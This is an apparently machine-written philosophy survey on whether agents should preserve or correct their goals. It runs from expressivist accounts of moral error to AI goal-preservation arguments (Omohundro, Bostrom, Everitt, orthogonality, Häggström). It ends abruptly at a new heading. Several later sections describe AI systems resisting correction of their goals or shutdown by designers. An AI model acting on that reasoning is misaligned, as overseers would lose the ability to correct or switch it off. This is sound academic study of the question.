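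The reply works better for pain than for honour. Skarsaune allows that natural selection may have misled people on matters less tied to pleasure and pain, but he thinks its influence there is weaker. For example, most people he knows reject the tendency to treat outsiders worse. So if Nora can trust her belief that suffering is bad, she can use it to question a feud that makes several people miserable. But Skarsaune's argument gives her no reason to think that suffering is bad, and it wouldn't help someone who seriously doubted that to work out which values to correct.

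### Blackburn on doubting one's own opinion

Expressivists have a different problem, because if a moral judgement expresses an attitude and doesn't describe a fact, it's hard to see how it could be mistaken. Quasi-realists, led by Simon Blackburn, start by explaining moral truth. They say that "It is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong", so both sentences express disapproval of stealing. Nora's friends can therefore call her view of honour false, because that only expresses their disagreement with it.

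But this doesn't explain what Nora is doing when she wonders whether she herself is wrong. If she thinks honour matters, she'll also say it's a fact that honour matters, which only repeats her opinion. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that this way of talking about facts can't explain how the facts could differ from what she thinks they are.

Blackburn explained moral error in his 1998 book *Ruling Passions*. He says that he admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence (quoted in Bex-Priestley 2018, *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*). Other people form bad opinions when they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that he never does. So to fear that a moral opinion is mistaken is to fear that one would give it up after a change one would count as an improvement.

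Blackburn uses the starting time of a film to show that people can be more committed to a way of forming beliefs than to a particular belief. Someone may think the film starts at eight but trust the cinema's listings more than her memory, so she checks them and is ready to change her mind. Similarly, Nora may care about honour but care more about being well informed and imaginative. She could then accept the year of reading even if there are no moral facts for her to discover.

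One of her present values would then outweigh another, as the preservation argument allows. She can also question her wish to be well informed, but only by relying on something else she admires. Blackburn compares this to inspecting a boat at sea, where you have to stand on one part to look at the others.

Nora can't defend her year of reading just by predicting that she'll be grateful for it. Blackburn makes this point with the example of a cult, whose members may be delighted that they joined and consider themselves much wiser, but their approval doesn't show that joining improved them.

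### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan argued that Blackburn's account is smug after all. He calls a moral belief stable if no change the believer would count as an improvement would lead them to give it up. A fundamental moral error is a stable but mistaken moral belief.

Philosophers often illustrate this with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants to maximise other people's suffering. His beliefs and desires fit together perfectly, and no change that he would count as an improvement would make him think torture is wrong. Most people would still say that he is mistaken. Egan's argument then goes like this:

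1. Other people, such as Caligula, can have moral beliefs that are stable but mistaken.
2. On Blackburn's account, one of my own beliefs is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. If the belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
4. So I can know in advance that none of my beliefs is both stable and mistaken.
5. So I have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make, and it is smug to think so.

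The guarantee means that if Nora is wrong about honour, some change she would welcome would correct her. She can't infer from it alone that she is right, because she may not know whether her view is stable. But even this guarantee is more than most people would claim for themselves. Someone brought up in a very narrow community might reasonably worry that its values had left her unable to recognise anything better.

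Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. So a belief can be stable without being true. If a sect had recruited Nora, her new beliefs might survive everything she would then regard as an improvement, such as longer hours with the leader, but not actual improvements, such as hearing from former members.

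That distinction is easy to apply to a sect member, because we can say which changes would be improvements for her, but it's harder to apply to one's own present views. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn still hadn't described the state of mind of someone who thinks, "This belief of mine might be stable but mistaken." As Bex-Priestley explains the argument, calling the belief stable means no change I consider an improvement will lead me to give it up. Thinking it might be mistaken means approving of some changes and believing they might lead me to give it up. But the changes I approve of are the ones I consider improvements, so Köhler concludes that the two thoughts are inconsistent.

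### Would a belief survive, or could it fail to?

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, first points out that Egan's idea of stability is ambiguous when a person goes through a series of changes. It could mean any of three things:

- Endgame stability: the belief would survive every series of changes that the person would count as improvements at the end, looking back.
- From-now stability: it would survive every series of changes that the person counts as improvements now.
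- Each-stage stability: it would survive every series in which the person would count each change as an improvement when it happened.

Ridge thinks the each-stage version is the right one for Egan's argument, because someone whose belief is stable in that sense cannot rationally give it up.

Nora's choice of standards also matters when she is deciding what to let happen to her. A sect might invite her to a free supper, then to a weekend retreat, then to take a vow of obedience. She might approve of each step as she reached it, and of the whole series at the end, even though the vow would horrify her now. Judging the series by her present standards would protect her from the sect. But it could also stop her from learning better standards, if she could recognise them as better only after improving her present ones.

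Ridge's answer to Egan depends on the difference between "would" and "could". He is very confident that if he dropped his pen, it would fall. But he hasn't completely ruled out a fairy holding it up, so he can consistently think that it might not fall. In the same way, Nora can believe that no improvement would change her mind about honour without being certain of it. When she says, "I might be mistaken," she expresses her remaining doubt.

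Egan could respond by considering someone who is certain that no improvement could change her mind. Ridge admits that such an expressivist couldn't think she might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be so certain of a substantive moral view. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but some able philosophers think nothing is good, and he can't rule out that they are right. Anyone who could rule it out would be smug whether or not she was an expressivist.

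### Bex-Priestley's concession

Bex-Priestley thinks the problem remains even for people who are suitably modest. Nora can suppose that her view of honour is in fact stable, although she doesn't know that it is, and ask what would follow. He argues that if she's an expressivist, she has to accept this conditional:

Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.

Realists think the moral facts might be ones that no improvement would lead a person to accept. Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realists can't say everything that realists say, though Blackburn had hoped they could. He doesn't mind this much, because he can still doubt every one of his moral views. He only can't consistently think that his mistakes are beyond correction, and he considers this healthier than thinking that he might be hopelessly cut off from the truth.

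Bex-Priestley also considers two ways of avoiding the asymmetry between himself and other people. One is to hope that everyone's views would eventually converge, so that even Caligula would change his mind if he kept improving by his own standards. The other is to say that Caligula's views are true relative to Caligula. Bex-Priestley accepts the asymmetry because he finds it plausible that Caligula would never change his mind, and can't believe that Caligula speaks the truth when he praises torture.

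Bex-Priestley says he has to check that each new person he meets isn't like Caligula, and he includes his own past and future selves. So the guarantee doesn't cover the person Nora will be after her year of reading, which is awkward for the correction argument. If she expects that person to hold unshakeable cruel views, she can now consider those views mistaken, however confident her later self will be. An expressivist can therefore welcome changes of the kinds she admires and resist others. This makes sense of correction, but she still judges her later self by her current values, as the preservation argument says she should.

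### How much objectivity does correction need?

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats ordinary smugness as a fault in how people handle disagreement, and thinks its opposite, having no confidence in one's own convictions, is also a fault. He cheerfully admits to being "pretty smug" about the wrongness of torture and cruelty, but notes that many people in the past were just as sure of moral views he rejects. His remedy is to be reasonably open in moral conversations and to expect the same of others, which expressivists can do as well as anyone.

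That is sensible advice for Nora and her cousin, who share enough values to argue usefully. But it doesn't explain what Nora could mean by "Perhaps Caligula is right and I'm wrong." Following Allan Gibbard, Lenman thinks expressivists need only a modest kind of objectivity.

Gibbard had defended this modesty against Street, who argued in 2011 that her dilemma also applies to quasi-realists if they say that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. Gibbard replied that quasi-realists needn't imitate what he calls "vast" realism, which treats people's judgements as signs of independent moral facts, much as a thermometer reading is a sign of the temperature. He said they can instead imitate a "tempered" realism, which has standards for when to trust a moral judgement but doesn't treat judgements fully as signs of such facts. On this view, when Nora corrects her opinion of honour, she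 replaces it with one formed in a more trustworthy way.

Later papers by Lam, Beddor and Gamester continued the debate. Gamester tries to say what makes a moral judgement correct without mentioning moral facts. On his account, a person's normative outlook is everything she thinks about morality, including her views about how to form moral views. Another outlook is accessible to her if she could reach it by a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards she had at that stage. Her present outlook and all the accessible ones form her "improvement set".

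In the first version of Gamester's theory, it is determinately correct for a person to believe something if and only if her improvement set favours it. Roughly, the set favours a judgement if, from anywhere in the set, she could reach a point where she accepts it for good. If the set favours neither a judgement nor its denial, there is no determinate answer.

Suppose Nora would permanently reject family honour if she read the Stoics first, but would permanently accept it if she read the anthropologists first. She would count the changes in either sequence as improvements. On Gamester's account, it is then indeterminate whether honour matters, so neither sequence would correct a mistake. He says moral inquiry would then seem pointless as a way of settling the question, and she might as well flip a coin. She might still prefer one sequence because she likes the person it would make her.

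Gamester uses the same idea to answer the charge of smugness. He thinks there is no determinate answer when reasonable people disagree fundamentally, so Nora needn't claim that she is right and they are wrong. He also explains how she can think a judgement might be mistaken even if her improvement set favours it. She may be an expressivist without being certain that expressivism is true. If some form of realism is true, the moral facts may differ from anything she would reach by improving her own outlook.

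This explanation allows expressivists to be humble, but only because they might be wrong about expressivism. An expressivist who had no doubts about her theory couldn't explain her moral fallibility this way.

### Being unsure and caring less

In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor proposes that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty. Ridge's answer to Egan also relies on the idea that people can be more or less confident in their moral views. Expressivists therefore have to explain what this confidence is if moral judgements are desire-like attitudes.

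Michael Smith argued in 2002 that anti-realists who treat moral judgements as desires can't account for three features of those judgements. The first is certainty, which is how confident the person is that something is good. The second is importance, which is how good they think it is. The third is robustness, which is how well their confidence would hold up as they learned more. A desire varies in strength and in how long it lasts. How long it lasts may represent robustness, but its strength would then have to represent both certainty and importance.

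Suppose Nora's friend Vera is certain that protecting the family's honour is worth 8. Nora is 80% confident that it's worth 10, and thinks that otherwise it's worth nothing. Its expected worth is 8 for both of them, so both will protect it if the alternative is a quiet life worth 5. But if Nora could first find out whether honour matters, she would expect to get 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Finding out is therefore worth 1 to her and nothing to Vera. If each woman's judgement were just a desire of strength 8, we couldn't explain why only Nora should want to inquire.

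Ridge once tried to explain moral confidence by the strength of a person's moral motives relative to her other motives. In a 2009 paper (online 2008), Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that falling in love would then change a person's confidence in all her fundamental moral views. If Nora fell in love during her year, she would become more or less sure that honour matters without encountering any argument about it.

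Ridge is cautiously optimistic that his newer theory can avoid this problem. On that theory, a moral outlook consists of intentions to reject certain standards and to act only in ways that the remaining standards allow. But he doesn't work out the details, and says that his reply to Egan is meant to reduce two problems to one. Another difficulty, raised by James Dreier, is that it's unclear what bets would correspond to a given degree of confidence in a fundamental moral claim. Someone who is 80% confident that a horse will win can bet on it, but it's hard to see who could settle a bet on whether pleasure is good.

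Without an account of moral confidence, an expressivist can still explain why Nora might read books that could change her mind, since she may admire well-informed people more than she cares about honour. But the expressivist can't work out how much a particular argument should change her view, as we can for beliefs using conditionalization, or calculate what the year of reading is worth.

### If every moral judgement is false

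Error theorists, who think that all moral judgements are false, try to preserve less of ordinary moral talk. On their view, no new moral value could be more accurate than an old one, but a rational agent should still accept two kinds of change.

An agent should give up its false moral beliefs, along with any concerns that depend on them. If Nora cares about honour only because she thinks it really ought to matter to everyone, she should stop caring about it once she becomes an error theorist.

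An agent can also accept changes that serve the desires it has left. Nora may love her uncle and dislike quarrels without believing that morality requires either. Error theory gives her no reason to give up those desires, and they may give her a reason to spend a year learning to care less about insults. But if she just wants people to respect her family, without claiming that this is worth wanting, she has no false belief to correct, and the preservation argument applies to her in full.

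### Answering to one's other values

Street's paper describes a constructivist view on which people can be wrong about their reasons even though only their own attitudes set the standard. On this view, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if that person would hold it in reflective equilibrium. People approach this state by testing each of their judgements against the others, and against the ordinary facts, until they all fit together.

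In Street's example, a man thinks that someone's belonging to an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. His judgement is mistaken if he would no longer hold it in reflective equilibrium. Nora may think that her neighbours deserve less consideration because of their family. But she may also think that nobody should suffer for something they can't help, such as the family they were born into. If she would keep only the second judgement in reflective equilibrium, she was wrong about her neighbours even before she noticed the conflict.

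Natural selection doesn't threaten this view in the way it threatens realism. It helped give people their starting values, and on this view moral truth depends on how those values would fare under scrutiny. In Street's example, people evolved to think that breaking their bones is bad, and this judgement holds up when they examine it in light of their other judgements.

A constructivist should therefore accept changes that come from this kind of scrutiny, including the loss of a final value, and be wary of changes that bypass it. So Nora should welcome an argument that her treatment of the neighbours conflicts with something she believes more firmly, but she has no such reason to take the drug. This is probably the clearest anti-realist version of the correction argument. But it gives no grounds for correcting Caligula, since his judgements already fit together and none counts against torture.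 On this view, he has the reasons he thinks he has, and other people can only oppose him.

### Life goals

Lukas Gloor, who also rejects moral realism, puts more weight on what people decide to care about. *The Life-Goals Framework* defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset", which includes looking for better ways to achieve the goal and trying to prevent changes to it. So resisting such changes is part of having a life goal, and replacing one is always a failure by the old goal's standards.

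Gloor thinks many of people's aims are only "life plans", which they pursue less strategically than life goals and usually to satisfy needs such as status or curiosity. People can see changing a life plan as personal growth, whereas someone who gives up a life goal may later feel that their past self was a different person. If Nora defends the family's name mainly to feel that she belongs somewhere, that aim may be a life plan. If it is, she should accept a change that gives her the same feeling with fewer feuds.

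If honour is a life goal, which changes she should accept depends on how she has specified it. A directly specified goal has definite content, such as keeping up the family's reputation, and she'd have reason to protect that content from the year of reading. An indirectly specified goal gives a method for working out what to pursue, such as aiming at whatever she would endorse after thinking about her goals for a long time in good conditions. With that goal, she should accept the changes this reflection leads to, but resist anything that would stop her reflecting.

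Gloor also allows that some life goals are "ill-inspired" because they rest on false beliefs or bad arguments. A person with agoraphobia might decide she wants to spend her life happily near her house, when this is really a way of coping with fear. It's hard to say exactly what makes a goal ill-inspired. Gloor considers the heroine of the film *Kill Bill*, who devotes herself to revenge on the man who shot her and killed her loved ones. Her obsession looks unhealthy, but Gloor hesitates to dismiss it and generally prefers to respect people's life goals.

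This gives Nora a reason to check the story of her great-grandfather and the strip of land, since she might not want to devote her life to honour if the family's claims were false. It gives her less reason to let other people talk her out of a goal she has thought about carefully.

Like Carlsmith, Gloor warns that even long reflection may not produce a definite result. But he doesn't think people can avoid this by leaving everything open. If Nora commits to neither a goal nor a way of choosing one, her aims will be too vague for her to say which changes she should accept.

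## The case that a rational agent preserves its goals, 2008 to 2025

Gloor defines a life goal so that anyone who has one already tries to stop it from changing. Stephen Omohundro thinks the definition doesn't need to include this, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives", which are tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

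### Chess robots and Gandhi's pill

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave about the paper in March 2008, begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot can rewrite its own program, a better algorithm will help it in every later game. But a rewrite that subtly alters its goal will also affect everything it does afterwards, and the results could be terrible by the standard of its present goal. Omohundro therefore expects the robot to study itself carefully before changing anything, and to spell out its goal so that the changes later versions make will also serve it.

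In his other example, an agent loves books until a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

Omohundro thinks that self-improving agents will come to maximise expected utility, since others can exploit anyone whose preferences conflict. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles. This is a good reason to have consistent preferences at any one time, but not to keep the same preferences over time. A person who moves to Chicago once, because she has come to like it better, isn't driving in circles. So the argument for preserving goals has to rely on what the agent now wants for the future.

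Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an example about Gandhi to illustrate why a rational agent would preserve its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that if he took it, he would probably kill people, and he doesn't want that to happen.

The example is persuasive partly because nearly everyone prefers Gandhi's values to the ones the pill would give him. According to the preservation argument, a contented murderer would have the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that would make him peaceful. Gandhi both wants not to kill and believes that killing is wrong, so we can't tell from his refusal whether the desire or the belief gives him his reason.

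Bostrom calls the protection of final goals "goal-content integrity", an idea he discussed again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If a program can copy itself or move between machines, the survival of any particular copy may not matter as long as something with the same goals carries on. People tend to care more about staying alive because, Bostrom says, survival is usually one of their final goals.

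He also finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns because not doing it would cause trouble for other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an agent could protect its goals without feeling any attachment to them.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt and colleagues studied when Omohundro's argument works. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and can choose any utility function for the next step. Real agents would have fewer opportunities to change their goals, so if an agent in the model keeps its goal, a more limited agent of the same kind should too.

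Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
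- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed agent will choose different moves.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the program earns 0.6 per move while it is trying to win, and would earn only 0.1 per move if it stopped trying. Each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady 0.6 adds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The program can make one more good move as it changes its goal.

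| Agent | Worth of keeping the goal | Worth of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

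Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. This holds only for situations that the agent reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but not in ways that make it serve its original goal less well. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, a result that also holds for ignorant agents.

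An agent therefore keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function. Proponents of the correction argument dispute the second condition. The theorem can't settle that dispute, because it assumes the condition and doesn't show that a rational agent must meet it. Since Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, they themselves call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well.

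A defender of the correction argument wouldn't want Nora to be a hedonistic agent either. The defender wants her to judge the future by what is really valuable. The model has no such standard, because it contains only the utility functions that an agent has or could give itself.

In the model, whether an agent keeps learning what to value also depends on how it learns. If learning overwrites the agent's utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. If family honour is Nora's original utility function and the year of reading would replace it, a realistic Nora would cancel the year. An agent of the kind Dewey proposed has no such reason to stop learning, because it keeps one fixed aim and revises its estimates of what serves that aim.

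The theorem covers only changes an agent makes to itself, although Everitt and colleagues also expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do. Nora is much less certain what her year would do to her, and the smaller she thinks the chance is that she'll stop caring about honour, the less it counts against going.

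### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent may sometimes have a reason to change its goals. For example, they say an agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. Bostrom adds that other people's preferences about an agent's goals could give it a reason to adopt the goals they prefer.

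An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone who is moved by compassion. Bostrom uses this to explain why some people decide to have a child they don't yet care about. They may already value becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. If Nora had always wanted to be less touchy, she could welcome the year of reading for a similar reason. But she would be acting on a final value that the year was not supposed to change.

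The exception most discussed in the literature concerns dealings with other agents. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose the machine cares only about paperclips. It will make 100 if Alice is nice and 50 if she is mean, and giving her the reward would mean making 20 fewer. Once she has been nice, the machine can make more paperclips by withholding the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean, and the machine makes 50 paperclips.

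Now suppose the machine first gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises and lets Alice see that it has done so. She is nice, the machine pays her, and it ends up with 80 paperclips. Changing its goal was right by its *old* goal. Omohundro had noted that a machine could deter attackers in the same way by coming to value revenge, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman.

Such a change makes sense only if others can see at least some of the agent's goals and the agent cares how they treat it. The agent might win Alice's trust through a reputation for honesty, without changing its goals. But Miller and colleagues point out that people would rely less on the reputation of a machine that could win back their trust by rewriting itself.

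They also tell a story in which a paperclip-making machine expects its programmers to switch it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it changes its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It even searches its own code for hidden instructions that might restore the old goal. The machine changed its goal for the sake of paperclips, and it now protects the new goal for the same reason it would once have protected the old one.

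By the end of the story, competition with other machines has forced the machine into so many small concessions that paperclips carry very little weight in its goals. So a series of changes can take an agent far from its original goals, even if each change serves the goals it has at the time. Miller and colleagues don't expect this to happen to a machine far more powerful than everything around it, because such a machine needn't worry about how others treat it.

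These cases refute the claim that a rational agent never deliberately changes its final goals. But they don't support the correction argument, because the machine's reasons for changing don't depend on whether the new goal is better. If Alice were nice only to machines that hated her neighbours, the machine would have the same reason to start hating her neighbours.

Miller and colleagues also describe an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When someone settles the conjecture, the agent changes what it pursues, but its utility function stays the same. Nora would be like this if she cared about honour only on the condition that honour matters.

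Addiction is another possible counterexample. Omohundro mentions rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and pressed a button all day instead of eating. Likewise, if a chess robot's utility depended on a stored count of its wins, it could stop playing and increase the count directly. Miller and colleagues reply that increasing the stored number must have been such a machine's final goal, and that winning was only a means to it. That fairly describes a robot whose designers specified its goal badly. But if we say that every abandoned goal was never the agent's final goal, no change of goal could count against the preservation argument.

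### Desires picked at random

The general tendency has exceptions, so it would help to know how strong it is. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses decision theory to work out what to expect of an agent whose intrinsic desires are picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality still biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had thought, towards preserving its desires.

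A simple case shows how such a bias could arise. An agent will open one of three doors tomorrow, and a random draw has determined which one it wants opened. Opening that door is worth 1 to it, and opening either of the others is worth nothing. If it keeps its desire, it can expect 1. If someone replaces the desire overnight with a new random draw from the same three, it will open the door it wants today only one time in three, so it can expect 1/3. We can predict, without knowing which door it wants, that it will prefer to keep its desire unless it is paid more than 2/3 to accept the change.

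This is a reasonable way to think about an agent whose goals we know nothing about. But drawing an agent's goals at random doesn't give it any beliefs about whether opening a door is *worth* wanting. The correction argument concerns agents that have such beliefs, so a bias among agents without them does little to weaken it.

### Marian and the wall

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. In a simplified version of one of its examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it.

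On the first day, Marian wants the wall blue and works on painting it. On the second day, she leaves it unfinished, but by then she doesn't want it blue. So she never seems to fail to pursue a goal she has at the time. Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that an agent that gives up a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They don't claim that agents will abandon their goals, or that keeping a goal isn't useful for achieving it.

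Critics reply that Marian is irrational about means on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue at that point, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. A painter can fail to get what she wants without being irrational, as when a freak storm washes the paint off. But if she never buys any paint, she is irrational even if a neighbour happens to paint the wall for her.

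Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply, which they call the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack a means necessary to one's goal. If Marian gave away her brushes on the first day, she would wake up on the second wanting a blue wall and unable to paint it. They make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because she then fails only after losing the goal, and so never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

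Whether this answer works depends on what Marian wanted on the first day. She might have wanted a blue wall only as long as she still wanted one, as people usually want tomorrow's sandwich only if they'll be hungry. Losing the goal would then do her no harm. But if she wanted the wall to end up blue regardless, losing the goal is as bad as losing the brushes, because either way the wall stays unfinished. Gandhi likewise wants people to stay alive whether or not he will still care about them after taking the pill.

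A common view about means and ends gives Southan, Ward and Semler some support. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality forbids the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. So Marian could comply by giving up her goal of a blue wall as soon as she decides against the button. In the example, though, she keeps the goal for the rest of the day while refusing what she knows it requires. The encyclopedia also reports the objection that the three options don't seem equally rational. Marian could comply by persuading herself that the button does nothing, for instance, but she would deserve little credit for doing so.

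In an online discussion of the paper, Southan said that its target is narrow and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI system to keep its goals. He found it plausible that such systems will judge every future moment by their current values, which would make them much like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents. But he regards that as a further assumption about the agent that doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone.

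He seems to be right. A hedonistic agent can be extremely good at choosing means, and so can an agent that cares only about what it achieves today. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve a goal if the goal is for the future and doesn't depend on the agent's continuing to have it, but skill at choosing means doesn't guarantee that an agent has goals like that. This limits what Omohundro and Bostrom can predict about unfamiliar machines, but it doesn't help Nora much, since she wants her family respected next year whether or not she'll still care.

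### Reasons for having an end

Southan also imagines Ally, an altruist, and Egon, who cares only about his own interests. He says that anyone who tells them both to protect their goals must explain why. The reason could be that each would lose something by their own present standards, which applies to both, or that altruism is worth keeping, which applies only to Ally.

These explanations appeal to different kinds of rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). The belief that an end is wrong is a reason against *having* that end, so it belongs to ends-rationality. It doesn't show that the end would be hard to achieve or that pursuing it would interfere with anything else.

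Gandhi can refuse the pill both because he doesn't want people killed and because he thinks killing them would be wrong. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on the first kind of reason, because their argument is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goal, including agents that have no opinion about whether their goals are worth having. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. So their argument can't depend on moral realism, even though an agent that believed in moral facts might have further reasons to keep or change its goals.

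If Gandhi's moral belief gives him a reason to refuse the pill, a similar belief could give the murderer a reason to take the pill that would make him peaceful. Suppose the murderer begins to suspect that killing is wrong. His desire to kill still gives him a reason to refuse, because he won't kill anyone once he is peaceful. But if he is ends-rational, his suspicion gives him a reason to take the pill, and he can recognise this while he still wants to kill.

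Nora could be in the same position on the evening before her year begins, if she cares about honour partly because she thinks it deserves her concern. Any doubt about whether it does is then already a reason for her to read the books, and she has to weigh that reason against the insults she expects her later self to let pass.

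## Would a highly intelligent agent adopt the true morality? From 2012 to 2026

Nora's doubt about whether honour deserves her concern gives her a reason to read. Another agent could ignore the same doubt, but some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent one wouldn't. It would ask whether its goals were worth having, work out the answer, and change them if they weren't. If these philosophers are right, the correction argument holds for the most intelligent agents, whatever they start out wanting.

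### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 paper rejects the idea that a highly intelligent agent would adopt the true morality. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent could, for example, want only to count grains of sand. TheTERM "orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis treats intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent.

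The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. The further claim that an agent will keep its goal comes from the preservation argument.

Bostrom says that Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. That seems right. Even if believing that sand-counting is worthless gave an agent some motive to stop, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh that motive.

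### Can an agent question everything except its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the correction argument's central idea against a well-known argument about AI:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

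They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has.

A program that plays chess better than any human isn't dangerous, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by killing its opponent. People who can think about a game from outside its rules can also question whether winning matters. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of killing its opponent to win couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning.

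They consider four possible replies:

1. Intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals.
2. They can, but they wouldn't.
3. They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
4. They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. This shows that intelligent agents can correct their goals, but not that they must. The orthogonality thesis requires only that, at any level of intelligence, some possible agents don't correct their goals.

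They also discuss two assumptions that could rescue the argument about AI. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for a machine to discover. They reply that anyone who relies on this assumption should state and defend it. The second is that a machine might see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. They doubt that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, which is the point that internalists and externalists dispute.

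### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström (2021) considers the four replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He rejects the first because a superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans in virtually every domain, including ethical reasoning. He rejects the fourth because researchers use "goal" to mean what an AI acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though how often might depend on its design. His defence therefore relies mostly on the third reply.

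Häggström explains goal-content integrity by imagining a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will nearly always produce more paperclips, so the machine keeps it.

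There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maximizer obeys only because doing so will result in more paperclips.

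Häggström also disputes Müller and Cannon's claim that his side arbitrarily assumes a machine can't consider ethical thoughts. One of their examples is the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. He replies that a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could consider this thought, but if "utility" means games won, the thought is false. Greater intelligence should make a machine less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

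If "negative utility" instead means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine could recognise that the thought is true but respond, in Häggström's words, "Yes, but so what". The remaining possibility is that "negative utility" refers to something objectively bad, and that recognising it would change what the machine wants.

### Lindenfors's question

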